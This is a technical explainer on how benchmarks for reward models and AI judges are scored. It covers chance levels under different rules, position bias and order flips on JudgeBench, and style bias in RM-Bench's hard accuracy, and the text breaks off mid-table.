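# Evaluation formats and chance levels in hard benchmarks for reward models and AI judges

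## What do these benchmarks ask of a judge, and what is a chance level?

A reward model is a language model retrained to read a prompt and a response and return a single number, higher for a better response. A generative judge is a language model prompted to compare or rate several responses and write out a verdict. The word "judge" covers both. Developers use judges to train chatbots, choose among draft answers and compare models, so they need a way to tell a good judge from a bad one.

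A benchmark for judges is a collection of prompts with responses that the builders have already ranked by quality. A judge's score is roughly how often it agrees with that ranking. The chance level is the score a judge would get by guessing. It depends on how many responses each item has, how many times the judge sees them, and how the scoring rule turns its verdicts into a score. A score of 50% may therefore be no better than guessing on one benchmark and fairly good on another.

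### What the judges do

The main use of reward models is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without further training. A language model generates N responses to one prompt, and the system uses the one with the highest reward. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists data filtering as a use. In all of these uses, an error in the reward model becomes an error in whatever it selects or trains.

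To build a reward model, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, developers typically copy a language model and add a final layer that outputs one number. They then train the copy on pairs of responses in which people, or other models, have marked one as better. Some of the "reward models" on the leaderboards began as something else. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chat model straight on such pairs, with no separate scorer, but the finished chat model implies a reward all the same:

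reward(prompt, response) = β · log(π / π_ref) + β · log Z

Here π is the probability that the trained model gives the response, π_ref is the probability that a reference model gives it, and β is a constant. Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The response with the higher ratio π/π_ref counts as better.

Generative judges need no extra layer, only a prompt, which can vary. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses one prompt that asks only for the preferred response and another that has the model write its own answer before analysing the two candidates. Some generative judges may declare a tie.

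A reward model usually scores each response separately, so the order of the responses doesn't matter. A generative judge that compares responses reads them in a single prompt, and their order can affect its verdict. Researchers call this position bias, and because of it Tan and colleagues run every generative judge twice on each pair, swapping the order the second time.

### From two scores to a preference

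A test item consists of a prompt, a chosen response (the one the benchmark labels as better) and one or more rejected responses. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. The chosen response correctly states that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. One rejected response is identical except that it replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A second rejected response repeats that mistake and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the three responses 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66, respectively.

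What do such numbers mean? For most reward models the answer comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. If two responses to the same prompt have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that the first is the preferred one is

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r₁) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), which depends only on the difference between the rewards. Adding ten to every score a reward model gives would therefore change none of its preferences. For this reason, we can compare two reward models' preferences but not their raw scores.

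In the cat example, this formula gives the correct response a probability of just over 50% against its one-word variant, which is almost no preference, because the gap is only 0.01. Against the longer wrong answer, the probability is about 45%, a mild preference for the wrong answer, which scores 0.18 higher.

Training uses the same expression. For each pair the reward model incurs a loss of

log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

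and the optimiser tries to make the average loss small. Equal rewards cost about 0.69. If the chosen response leads by two points the loss falls to about 0.13, and if it trails by two points the loss is about 2.13. So training rewards wide margins in the right direction.

Benchmark scores mostly don't depend on the size of the margin. An item counts as correct if the chosen response has the higher reward, and pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs for which that holds. In the cat example, a lead of 0.01 counts as fully correct and a deficit of 0.18 as fully wrong. This makes the score easy to compute and to compare across very different judges, including generative judges that only name a winner and so have no margin to report. But a judge can get credit for preferences that are close to 50/50.

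### The first RewardBench, and why harder sets followed

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in 2024 and described it as the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models. Every item has one chosen and one rejected response, and the basic score is pairwise accuracy. The core set has 2,985 of these pairs in four sections: 358 of ordinary chat, 456 of harder chat, 740 on safety and 1,431 on mathematics and code. A fifth section, with half the weight of each of the others, adds about 17,200 pairs from older preference datasets.

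The full leaderboard has a row labeled "random" with 50.0 in every column. Several reward models scored lower, including one with 45.4% overall. Another, a small model from the OpenAssistant project, scored 83.2% on ordinary chat but 22.8% on the harder chat section, which contains many pairs designed to fool judges. A judge can score that far below chance only if something in the responses consistently leads it to prefer the wrong one.

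RewardBench was already an attempt to base labels on checkable reasons, such as a bug or a false statement, rather than on opinion alone. Part of the motive was that older datasets record what human annotators liked, and annotators disagree. Lambert and colleagues cite a resulting accuracy ceiling of 60 to 70% on some of those datasets, so a score of 68% there could be close to the best any judge can do.

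High scores became a problem for RewardBench. When Tan and colleagues ran their comparison, the strongest model scored up to 97% on its reasoning pairs. They suspect contamination, because PRM800K, the dataset behind the mathematics pairs, is widely used to train reward models. That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. On JudgeBench, their own set of difficult pairs, the best reward model they tried scored 64%.

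Tan and colleagues also object to human preference as a standard for hard questions. Checking a proof or a program takes expertise and time, and crowd workers who have neither may prefer the response that sounds more plausible or is longer. Tan and colleagues propose a fixed order of priorities: a response must first follow the instruction, then be factually and logically correct, and style should matter only between responses that do both. For the question "What is the capital of Spain?", "Barcelona" beats "1+1=2" because it follows the instruction, even though it is false and "1+1=2" is true. If both responses follow the instruction, the correct one wins, even if it is badly written.

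Builders can easily make pairs by taking the chosen response from a strong language model and the rejected one from a weak model. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model may then succeed by recognising the strong model's style, without detecting any error in the content. RM-Bench, which tests whether style can mislead a reward model, therefore uses the same model for both responses in most of its pairs. Malik and colleagues add that many earlier benchmarks borrowed their prompts from tests that developers also use on finished chatbots. This overlap makes it hard to interpret a correlation between the benchmark scores and the chatbot scores. RewardBench 2 takes most of its prompts from unreleased human conversations. Most of its items have one correct response and three incorrect ones, and leading models score 20 or more points lower on it than on the first RewardBench.

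The description "objectively correct" fits these newer sets best in mathematics and code, where builders can check a final answer or run a test. It fits less well for factuality in RewardBench 2, where two language models had to agree on the labels and the researchers spot-checked them. A judge that shares those models' errors could look somewhat better on that part than it is.

### What a chance level is

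A benchmark's chance level is the average score that a specified kind of guesser would get over many runs under the benchmark's scoring rule. If the guesser's expected credit on item i is cᵢ and the benchmark has n equally weighted items, the chance level is (c₁ + … + cₙ) / n. For a guesser that sees each pair once and flips a coin, every cᵢ is ½, so the chance level is 50%, as in the "random" row of the first RewardBench.

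The definition has two parts, the rule and the guesser, and "random guessing" doesn't specify the guesser precisely. Five guessers are enough to cover the formats in use.

- The fresh coin flips anew each time it sees an item. If the same pair comes round again in the other order, it makes a second, independent guess. With four responses it draws one of the four.
- The consistent guesser picks a response at random and stays with that response when the order changes. An uninformed reward model behaves like this, because it scores each response separately.
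- The first-position guesser always names the response that comes first. It is position bias in its purest form.
- The longer-response guesser always picks the longer text. Lambert and colleagues tried to deny it any advantage by making their chosen responses similar in length to the rejected ones, or shorter. In the cat example it would pick the third response, as URM-LLaMa-3-8B did.
- The constant scorer gives everything the same score. It expresses no preference at all, so what it earns depends entirely on how the benchmark credits ties.

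Real judges behave somewhat like the constant scorer. When Malik and colleagues had generative judges rate responses one at a time from 1 to 10, the judges tended to give several of the four responses in an item the same rating.

The distinction between the guessers matters because they can get the same score for different reasons. Suppose the chosen response is the longer one in exactly half of a benchmark's pairs. The guesser that always picks the longer response then scores 50%, the same as the coin, although its choices aren't random. A developer who used it to train a chatbot would get long answers, whereas training with the coin wouldn't favour any particular kind of answer.

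Scores from formats with different chance levels are hard to compare as they stand. A simple rescaling helps:

chance-corrected score = (score − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

The result is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge that does as well as the guesser, and negative for a judge that does worse. A score of 70% becomes 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40 if the chance level is 50%, and 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60 if it is 25%.

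The formula assumes a judge that can tell the responses apart on a share k of the items and guesses on the rest. Its expected score is k + (1 − k) × chance level, and solving for k gives the expression above. A judge that scores 70% on pairs would be solving 40% of the items and gaining another 30 points by luck. With four responses per item, a judge with the same score would be solving 60% and gaining only 10 points by luck. Real judges don't fit this model exactly, because they have biases and half-formed preferences. The correction also doesn't adjust for one benchmark having harder questions than another, and it depends on using the right chance level.

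The four benchmark papers each state a chance level for a guesser they describe only as random. Three give 50%, although their scoring rules differ.

| Benchmark | Format | Chance level the authors state | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | One choice between two responses | 50% | Lambert and colleagues |
| JudgeBench | The same choice in both orders, with the two verdicts combined | 50% | Tan and colleagues |
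| RM-Bench | One choice between two responses, while style favours the right one, the wrong one or neither | 50% | Liu and colleagues |
| RewardBench 2 | One choice among four responses (its "Ties" section has a separate rule) | 25% | Malik and colleagues |

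## What score does guessing earn when a judge must answer in both orders?

A generative judge sees every JudgeBench pair twice, once in each order, and normally has to answer correctly both times. A judge that flips a coin for each answer does this only a quarter of the time. Tan and colleagues state a chance level of 50%, which would be right for coin flipping if each pair were shown once. That figure does hold for some other guessers, and many of the published scores look different depending on which guesser they are compared with.

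### How JudgeBench builds and scores a pair

JudgeBench has 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. The questions come from existing tests with checkable answers. The knowledge pairs come from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions with up to ten options each. The reasoning puzzles and mathematics problems come from LiveBench, and the coding problems come from LiveCodeBench.

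For each question, Tan and colleagues sampled several responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o and checked the answers automatically. They dropped the questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, and for each of the rest they paired a correct response with an incorrect one. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question reliably will also struggle to tell its good answers from its bad ones. An automatic checker can mark a right answer wrong because of its formatting, so they also had GPT-4o-mini grade each response and discarded any on which the two graders disagreed.

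Because GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, they are similar in style and length. Correct responses average 562 tokens (word pieces) and incorrect ones 561, so a guesser that always picks the longer response gains little. However, this design makes the set unusually hard for GPT-4o as a judge. Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from the responses of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% on the first set to 44.8% on the second, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%.

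The scoring rule combines a generative judge's verdicts in the two orders:

- Two correct verdicts count as correct.
- One correct verdict and one tie also count as correct.
- One correct and one incorrect verdict count as wrong.
- Two ties count as wrong, as does any other combination without a correct verdict.

Tan and colleagues justify the third and fourth lines by saying that such a judge is either guessing or unable to tell the responses apart. Reward models judge each pair only once, so the rule doesn't apply to them.

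### What each guesser earns

A judge that flips a new coin for each order has a ½ chance of picking the correct response each time. The flips are independent, so it gets both right with probability ¼, and its chance level is 25%.

Ties can raise that. Suppose a guesser declares a tie with probability t and otherwise flips a coin, so that in each order it is correct with probability (1 − t)/2. It can earn credit in two ways:

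- two correct verdicts, with probability (1 − t)²/4
- one correct verdict and one tie, in either sequence, with probability 2 · t · (1 − t)/2 = t(1 − t)

The sum simplifies to

chance level = (1 − t)(1 + 3t) / 4

A judge that declares a tie with probability t in each order, and otherwise picks either response at random, scores 25% when t = 0. Its score peaks at 33.3% when t = 1/3. Occasional ties help because a correct guess in one order still counts if the other order is a tie, whereas a second random pick would be wrong half the time. When ties are too frequent, the score falls because more pairs are tied in both orders, which earns nothing. A judge that always declares a tie scores 0%.

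A judge that always picks the first response also scores 0%, because it is right in only one of the two orders for every pair. More generally, a judge that ignores the content and picks the first response with probability p scores p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. Mistral-7B, a small open model, came close to this behaviour in Tan and colleagues' tests. With the plain prompt, it chose response A in 624 of 700 verdicts, so p is about 0.89. The formula gives 9.7%, and the model scored 7.43%.

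A guesser that keeps its pick when the order changes scores 50%. So does a reward model that assigns random scores, though ties need a separate rule. A generative judge can also be consistent in this way. If it always prefers the more confident-sounding response, and confidence is unrelated to correctness on these pairs, it will be right in both orders on half the pairs and wrong in both orders on the rest.

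The fresh coin flip represents a judge whose verdict on the swapped prompt is unrelated to its verdict on the original. Nearly all the judges in Tan and colleagues' tests involved no actual randomness, because they ran at temperature zero, meaning they always chose the most likely next token.

### Order flips link the two kinds of score

For a judge that always names a winner, the order-flip rate shows which guesser is the right comparison. Each pair falls into one of three groups: right in both orders (share a), wrong in both (share w) or flipped (share f), with a + w + f = 1. A flipped pair is right in exactly one of the two orders. If s is the mean single-order accuracy, that is, the average of the judge's pairwise accuracy in the two orders, then

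s = a + f/2, and so a = s − f/2

Both-order accuracy is mean single-order accuracy minus half the order-flip rate.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives enough figures to check this on a real judge. JEV is a commercial judge that returns a probability for each label and no text. On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, it was right on 275 (78.6%) in the first order tried and on 259 (74.0%) in both orders, and it flipped on 39 (11.1%). So it was right on 16 of the flipped pairs in the first order and must have been right on the other 23 in the second, for a second-order total of 282 (80.6%). The mean of the two orders is 79.6%, and subtracting half the flip rate gives 74.0%, which matches the share it got right in both orders. Using the first order's 78.6% instead of the mean would have given 73.0%, because accuracy in one order is only an estimate of the mean.

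Some judges lose far more accuracy to flips. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.0% in a single order. It flipped on 99 pairs (28.3%), choosing the first-shown response both times on 83 and the second-shown both times on 16. If 64.0% is close to its mean over the two orders, its both-order accuracy is about 50%, which is JudgeBench's stated chance level, rather than 14 points above it.

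The formula also brings the different chance levels together. If a guesser always names a winner and its choices have nothing to do with correctness, its mean single-order accuracy is 50%, whatever its habits. Its both-order accuracy is therefore

chance level at flip rate f = (1 − f) / 2

When a judge must pick the better response in both orders to get credit, a guesser that sticks with the same response in both orders scores 50%. A guesser that tosses a coin each time changes its pick on half the pairs and scores 25%. One that always picks the first response changes its pick on every pair and scores 0%. A judge that changes its pick on 20% of pairs should be compared with a chance level of 40%, which is half of the 80% of pairs where its pick stays the same.

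### Were the 2024 judges worse than random?

GPT-4o with the plain prompt scored 50.86%, which Tan and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. The formula applies because that prompt has no tie option. GPT-4o was right in both orders on 178 pairs. If its verdict never changed with the order, it was wrong in both orders on the other 172, and the description is fair. But if its verdict changed on 20% of pairs, it was wrong in both orders on only 102, and its accuracy averaged across the two orders was about 61%.

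The paper's table of inconsistency rates covers the fine-tuned judges but not GPT-4o, so we can't tell from the 50.86% alone whether GPT-4o did better than guessing. It probably did, because a flip rate near zero would be surprising. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) reports a flip rate of 21.9% for a generative judge across several benchmarks, and GPT-4.1 mini's rate on these same pairs was even higher.

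A stronger claim concerns the fine-tuned judges, which are language models that developers trained further to compare responses. Tan and colleagues write that all of them except the two from Skywork, a developer of judges and reward models, fall significantly below the random baseline. Measured against 50%, that is true. But their appendix also counts how often each judge named response A, named response B, declared a tie or produced something unreadable, and these counts allow a fairer test. Take a guesser with the same mix of verdicts as the judge but no knowledge of the content, and let its verdicts in the two orders be independent. If it names the first response with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, and ties with probability t, its chance level is

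p₁p₂ + t(p₁ + p₂)

The last column below applies this formula to the published counts, taking A as the response shown first. The paper's rule doesn't cover a pair with one correct verdict and one unreadable one, so judges that gave unreadable verdicts have two figures, a lower one with those verdicts counted as wrong and a higher one with them counted as ties.

| Fine-tuned judge | JudgeBench score (%) | Guesser with the same mix of verdicts (%) |
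|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | 13.14 | 16.6–18.6 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 25.14 | 27.9 |
| JudgeLM-13B | 26.86 | 27.1 |
| Prometheus2-7b | 34.86 | 18.7–28.0 |
| JudgeLM-33B | 35.71 | 29.9 |
| AutoJ | 36.57 | 26.8 |
| Prometheus2-bgb-8x7b | 39.43 | 10.5–33.3 |
| Prometheus2-8x7b | 40.29 | 22.2–27.7 |
| Skywork-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 53.43 | 25.0 |
| Skywork-LLaMA-3.1-70B | 57.43 | 24.7 |

Only PandaLM and the two smaller JudgeLM models fail to beat their matching guesser. JudgeLM-7B's 25.14% is about what coin flips would earn, although it is far below 50%. PandaLM scored 13.14% mainly because it failed to choose, not because it preferred wrong answers. It declared a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts, and two ties count as wrong. PandaLM and JudgeLM could also process only 2,048 tokens, so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginnings of many responses.

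The other five judges below 50% all beat their matching guessers, though JudgeLM-33B's lead of about six points could be partly due to luck. All eight score below the consistent guesser's 50%, but unlike that guesser, they gave inconsistent verdicts on 29% to 60% of pairs. So calling them "below random" is correct only when comparing them with a guesser that is much more consistent than they are.

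Beating the matching guesser is still weak evidence of skill. A judge that consistently prefers an irrelevant feature would beat it too, because consistency alone raises the score towards 50%. The flip rate is needed to separate skill from consistency, but published inconsistency rates aren't always flip rates. PandaLM's rate of 29.14%, for example, amounts to 102 pairs. If all of those were flips, they would require 204 verdicts that name a winner, but PandaLM gave only 159. Its rate must include pairs where one verdict was a tie or unreadable.

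The formula is exact for the two Skywork judges because they never tied and never gave an unreadable verdict. The 8B model flipped on 18.86% of pairs and scored 53.43%, while a guesser with the same flip rate would score 40.6%. The 70B model flipped on 18.29%, for a chance level of 40.9%, and scored 57.43%. Averaged over the two orders, their accuracies were 62.9% and 66.6%. Both judges did better than guessing, by a wider margin than comparing their scores with 50% suggests.

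### Reward models against judges on the same pairs

Tan and colleagues report that Skywork's 8B reward model scored 62.29%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model it was trained from, scored 40.86% as a judge. They call this a huge margin and take it to show that training a specialised verifier works. But the reward model answers only once per pair, so guessing would earn it 50%, while the base model must still be right when the order is swapped.

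Correcting each score for its own chance level gives the reward model (62.29 − 50)/50 = 0.25. The base model gets 0.21 if we assume it guesses by flipping a coin, and 0.11 if we assume it declares a tie a third of the time and flips a coin otherwise. The reward model stays ahead, but by much less than the 21-point difference in raw scores implies. Without ties, the two would have the same single-order accuracy if the base model's flip rate were about 43%, and several judges in the paper were that inconsistent. Knowing the base model's actual flip rate would settle whether the reward model is more accurate in a single order.

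The Skywork 8B judge in the same paper is a better comparison because it also started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its published score of 53.43% is nine points below the reward model's 62.29%, but its mean single-order accuracy is slightly higher, at 62.9%. The whole nine-point gap comes from pairs where the judge changed its verdict when the order was reversed.

Whether a benchmark should penalize judges for changing their verdict when the answers are swapped depends on how the judge will be used. A developer who asks the judge once per pair, in a random order, will get the mean single-order accuracy, which both-order accuracy understates. A developer who asks twice and discards contradictions cares about accuracy on the remaining pairs. The Skywork 8B judge would keep 81% of the pairs and be right on about 66% of those. Reward models have the advantage of needing only one pass and leaving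 no contradictions to resolve, but they aren't necessarily better at identifying the correct answer.

The same caution applies to the paper's observation that Skywork's 27B reward model matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 64.29% each. Unless Claude never flipped or tied, its individual verdicts carried more information than the equal scores suggest. On coding, even the raw scores differ. Four of the five reward models got exactly 50.00%, the score expected from chance, while GPT-4o with the plain prompt got 61.90% despite having to answer in both orders. With only 42 coding pairs, luck may account for part of that gap.

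### Later rules for the same two orders

Researchers who use JudgeBench now score it in at least four ways.

The simplest method is to show the judge each pair once. *RTLC* (2026), which tests a way of prompting Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge, scores JudgeBench as plain accuracy on A-or-B answers and counts any other output as wrong. Li and colleagues also use a single order for their main results, chosen at random for each pair. With a random order, a guesser scores 50% on average whether it flips a coin, always picks the first response, or would pick the same response in either order.

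When each presentation is scored separately, a judge that always picks the same position scores about 0.500 only if the correct response's position is random or balanced. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive judges are to the wording of their prompts, originally put the correct response first every time. Most judges therefore received a perfect 1.000 on its main measure because of the layout, not their judgment. The corrected version shows every item in both orders and scores each presentation separately, so a judge that always answers "A" gets 0.500. Nandakishore also lists 0.500 on JudgeBench for both an always-first guesser and a random one, but under JudgeBench's own rule the always-first guesser would get 0 and the random one about 0.25.

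A second approach averages the two orders before choosing a winner. Li and colleagues do this with the probabilities that JEV returns. If p₁(A, B) is the probability the judge gives to the first-shown response when A comes first, the averaged probability for A is

½ · [p₁(A, B) + 1 − p₁(B, A)]

The response with the higher average wins, and an exact tie gets half credit. Suppose a judge gives the first response 90% every time. Its average for response A is ½ · (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.5, a tie, so it earns 50%, compared with 0% under JudgeBench's rule. Position bias that is the same on every pair cancels out, and the chance level is again 50% for all three guessers. Averaging can also produce the right answer on pairs where the judge contradicted itself, because the more confident of its two verdicts decides the winner. On 270 of the JudgeBench pairs, averaging raised JEV's score from 79.3% to 81.3%,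 a gain small enough to be chance.

The third approach, used in *GRP* (Song, Zheng and Luo, 2025), requires a correct verdict in both orders. This is stricter than JudgeBench's rule, which also accepts one correct verdict and one tie. A judge that ties with probability t and otherwise flips a coin has a chance level of (1 − t)²/4, which is 25% with no ties and falls as ties become more common. The two rules are identical for judges that never tie. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls the strict version "consistent accuracy" and describes evaluation in both orders as standard practice. It cites JudgeBench as an example, though JudgeBench's rule is more lenient on ties.

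| Scoring rule | Coin | Coin that ties a third of the time | First-position guesser | Consistent guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order, placed at random, ties wrong | 50% | 33.3% | 50% | 50% |
| Average of both orders, remaining ties worth half | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| JudgeBench's own rule | 25% | 33.3% | 0% | 50% |
| Both orders correct, ties wrong | 25% | 11.1% | 0% | 50% |

The scores of Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, show how much the treatment of ties may matter. Tan and colleagues report 33.14% under their rule, and Song and colleagues report 16.00% under the strict one. A judge that guesses at random but declares a tie a fifth of the time would score 32% and 16%. Haiku's scores therefore give little reason to think it did better than guessing, though they don't prove it was guessing, since the two teams ran it separately and other patterns of verdicts could produce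 the same pair of scores.

Song and colleagues' main finding was that judges scored higher when asked which response was worse, instead of which was better, with the answer then reversed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 60.00% to 66.00%, a late-2024 version of GPT-4o from 61.71% to 66.23%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 57.14% to 59.43%. By the flip formula, a six-point gain could come from a 12-point fall in the flip rate with no improvement in single-order accuracy. The researchers say that reversing the question seems to reduce inconsistent verdicts, and that they haven't separated this from better judgment.

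Other benchmarks have also adopted consistent accuracy. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, which has 2,000 pairs of responses based on a supplied document. Judges must assess, in order, whether refusing to answer was appropriate, whether each response is faithful to the document, how complete it is and how concise it is. The best judge, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%, and the abstract says that it "barely reaches 55% consistent accuracy", without giving a chance level. A coin flip in each order would earn 25%, which gives o1 a chance-corrected score of 0.40, but a reader who assumes chance is 50% would think o1 had nearly failed. If o1 flipped on 20% of the pairs, the fairest baseline would be the 40% earned by guessing with the same flip rate, and o1's single-order accuracy would be about 65%. Reporting the 25% baseline and each judge's flip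 rate would let readers make these comparisons.

### The newest JudgeBench scores

The scores below come from 2025 and 2026 publications and from the reasoning models that Tan and colleagues include alongside their 2024 judges. Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

| Judge | JudgeBench score (%) | Rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.14 | JudgeBench's own | Tan and colleagues |
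| o3-mini (high effort) | 80.86 | JudgeBench's own | Tan and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reversed question | 66.00 | Both orders correct | Song and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, reversed question | 66.23 | Both orders correct | Song and colleagues |
| JEV | 78.6 | One order | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4 | One order | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9 | One order | Li and colleagues |
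| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1 | One order | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1 | One order | Li and colleagues |

The rows aren't all directly comparable. For instance, JEV's both-order accuracy is 74.0%, almost seven points behind o3-mini, though the table shows a gap of about two points. The prompts also differ. Tan and colleagues had o3-mini write its own answer before judging, while Li and colleagues asked for a verdict and probabilities with no explanation.

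The choice of rule hardly matters at the top of the table. GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict between orders on only three of the 350 pairs (0.9%). Even if it had been right on all three in the order that Li and colleagues scored, its both-order accuracy would be 92.3%, about 11 points above o3-mini's. It also scored 94.7% in a single order on 170 pairs from the Claude-written set. A team member who couldn't see the labels or the judges' verdicts reviewed the 69 original pairs on which GPT-6 Astra and JEV disagreed, and sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57, sided with JEV on one, and reached no decision on 11. The strongest judges of 2026 can therefore tell most of these answers apart in either order, on a benchmark where GPT-4o's score had looked like guessing.

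## What does hard accuracy measure, and why can it fall below 50%?

RM-Bench uses only one verdict per pair, so its scores don't depend on whether a judge is consistent when the responses swap order. Its difficulty comes from style. Liu and colleagues prepared every response in three styles, from a short summary to a long answer with headings and bullet points, and compared every correct version with every incorrect one. Hard accuracy is the share of correct verdicts when the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. Random guessing gives 50%, and as on the first RewardBench, a judge can score well below that only if something biases it towards the incorrect response.

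### How RM-Bench builds its pairs

The benchmark has 1,327 prompts: 129 in Chat, 441 in Safety, 529 in mathematics and 228 in code. For Chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then inserted a factual error into a copy, following 23 worked examples of how to corrupt a sentence. Human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues sampled several GPT-4o answers to each problem and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

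The safety data consists of 157 prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and 284 harmful prompts. The chosen response answers the harmless prompts and refuses the harmful ones, while the rejected response does the opposite. For the harmful prompts, the rejected response comes from an uncensored Llama model. The difference between answering and refusing is much easier to spot than a single wrong fact.

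The original responses are detailed and use Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold text and bullet points. GPT-4o removed the formatting to make a detailed plain-text version, then summarised that version to make a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three chosen and three rejected responses, which gives nine comparisons per prompt and 11,943 in total.

### Reading the matrix

The nine comparisons form a 3×3 matrix of accuracies. The figures below are invented, but their averages are close to what internlm2-20b-reward, a reward model from 2024, scored in Chat.

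| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| **Chosen: detailed** | 92% | 72% | 35% |
| **Chosen: Markdown** | 98% | 90% | 74% |

- Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the chosen response has the more elaborate style: (92 + 98 + 90) / 3 = 93.3%.
- Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal, where the styles match: (70 + 72 + 74) / 3 = 72%.
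- Hard accuracy is the average of the three cells above the diagonal, where the rejected response has the more elaborate style: (30 + 10 + 35) / 3 = 25%.

The average of all nine cells is 63.4%. Liu and colleagues calculate these figures separately for each domain and then average the four domains with equal weight.

Hard accuracy combines three comparisons. The first compares a concise response with a detailed one, so it mainly tests length. The second compares plain text with Markdown. The third has both differences and is by far the hardest in the invented matrix. Two judges could have the same hard accuracy even if one is weak on length and the other on formatting, and only the full matrix would show this.

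### What guessers score

A judge that looks only at style gets very different results from a coin flip:

| Guesser | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the more elaborate style | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Always picks the plainer style | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The two style guessers get 50% on normal accuracy only if they choose at random when the styles match. If they gave both responses the same reward, they would get 0%, because RM-Bench counts ties as wrong.

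A guesser that picks the longer text is not quite the same as one that picks the more elaborate style, because the correct and incorrect versions differ in length too. Liu and colleagues give these average token counts:

| Domain | Chosen: concise / detailed / Markdown | Rejected: concise / detailed / Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 / 351 / 423 | 40 / 406 / 489 |
| Safety | 25 / 172 / 385 | 29 / 183 / 438 |
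| Mathematics | 319 / 500 / 720 | 321 / 504 / 720 |
| Code | 503 / 628 / 664 | 488 / 623 / 658 |

In Chat, the rejected response averages 55 tokens longer than the chosen one when both are detailed plain text, and 66 tokens longer when both use Markdown. If most pairs follow these averages, always picking the longer response gives a normal accuracy below 50% in Chat, and always picking the shorter one gives a normal accuracy above 50%. Picking the longer response would probably also get some easy comparisons wrong, because chosen Markdown responses in Chat average 423 tokens, only slightly more than the 406 for rejected plain-text ones.

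The imbalance is larger than the Safety averages show. Full answers tend to be longer than refusals, so picking the longer response is usually right on the harmless prompts and wrong on the harmful ones.

One way to check whether a judge follows only style, like the style guessers, is to add its easy and hard accuracies. If it ignores content, its style preference helps on easy comparisons as often as it hurts on hard ones, so the two accuracies add up to 100%, though the length differences make this approximate. One reward model, trained on votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, scored 87.0% on easy and 15.5% on hard, a total of 102.5%, so it was doing little except following style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the best average in the paper, scored 89.0% and 46.6%, a total of 135.6%, so it clearly responds to content even though its hard accuracy is below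 50%.

### When style outweighs substance

A small model shows how both can be true. Suppose a judge's preference for the chosen response is the sum of three parts: its sensitivity to substance, s; the pull of style, b, which is positive if the judge likes elaborate responses; and random noise with a standard normal distribution. The judge is right when the sum is positive. Style helps on easy comparisons, cancels out on normal ones and hurts on hard ones, so

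easy = Φ(s + b)
normal = Φ(s)
hard = Φ(s − b)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It is 50% at z = 0 and about 84% at z = 1.

In this model, hard accuracy falls below 50% exactly when b is larger than s. A judge with 50% hard accuracy may have no sensitivity to substance and no style preference, or it may have both in equal strength. Normal accuracy distinguishes the two cases, because it is 50% for the first judge and higher for the second.

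The values of s and b below come from fitting this model to the easy and hard accuracies published by Liu and colleagues, who don't use the model themselves. The fit doesn't use normal accuracy, so normal accuracy can test it. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct is a chat model trained with DPO, used here as a reward model.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | s | b | Normal accuracy the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
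| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 71.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.35 | −0.16 | 63.6% |

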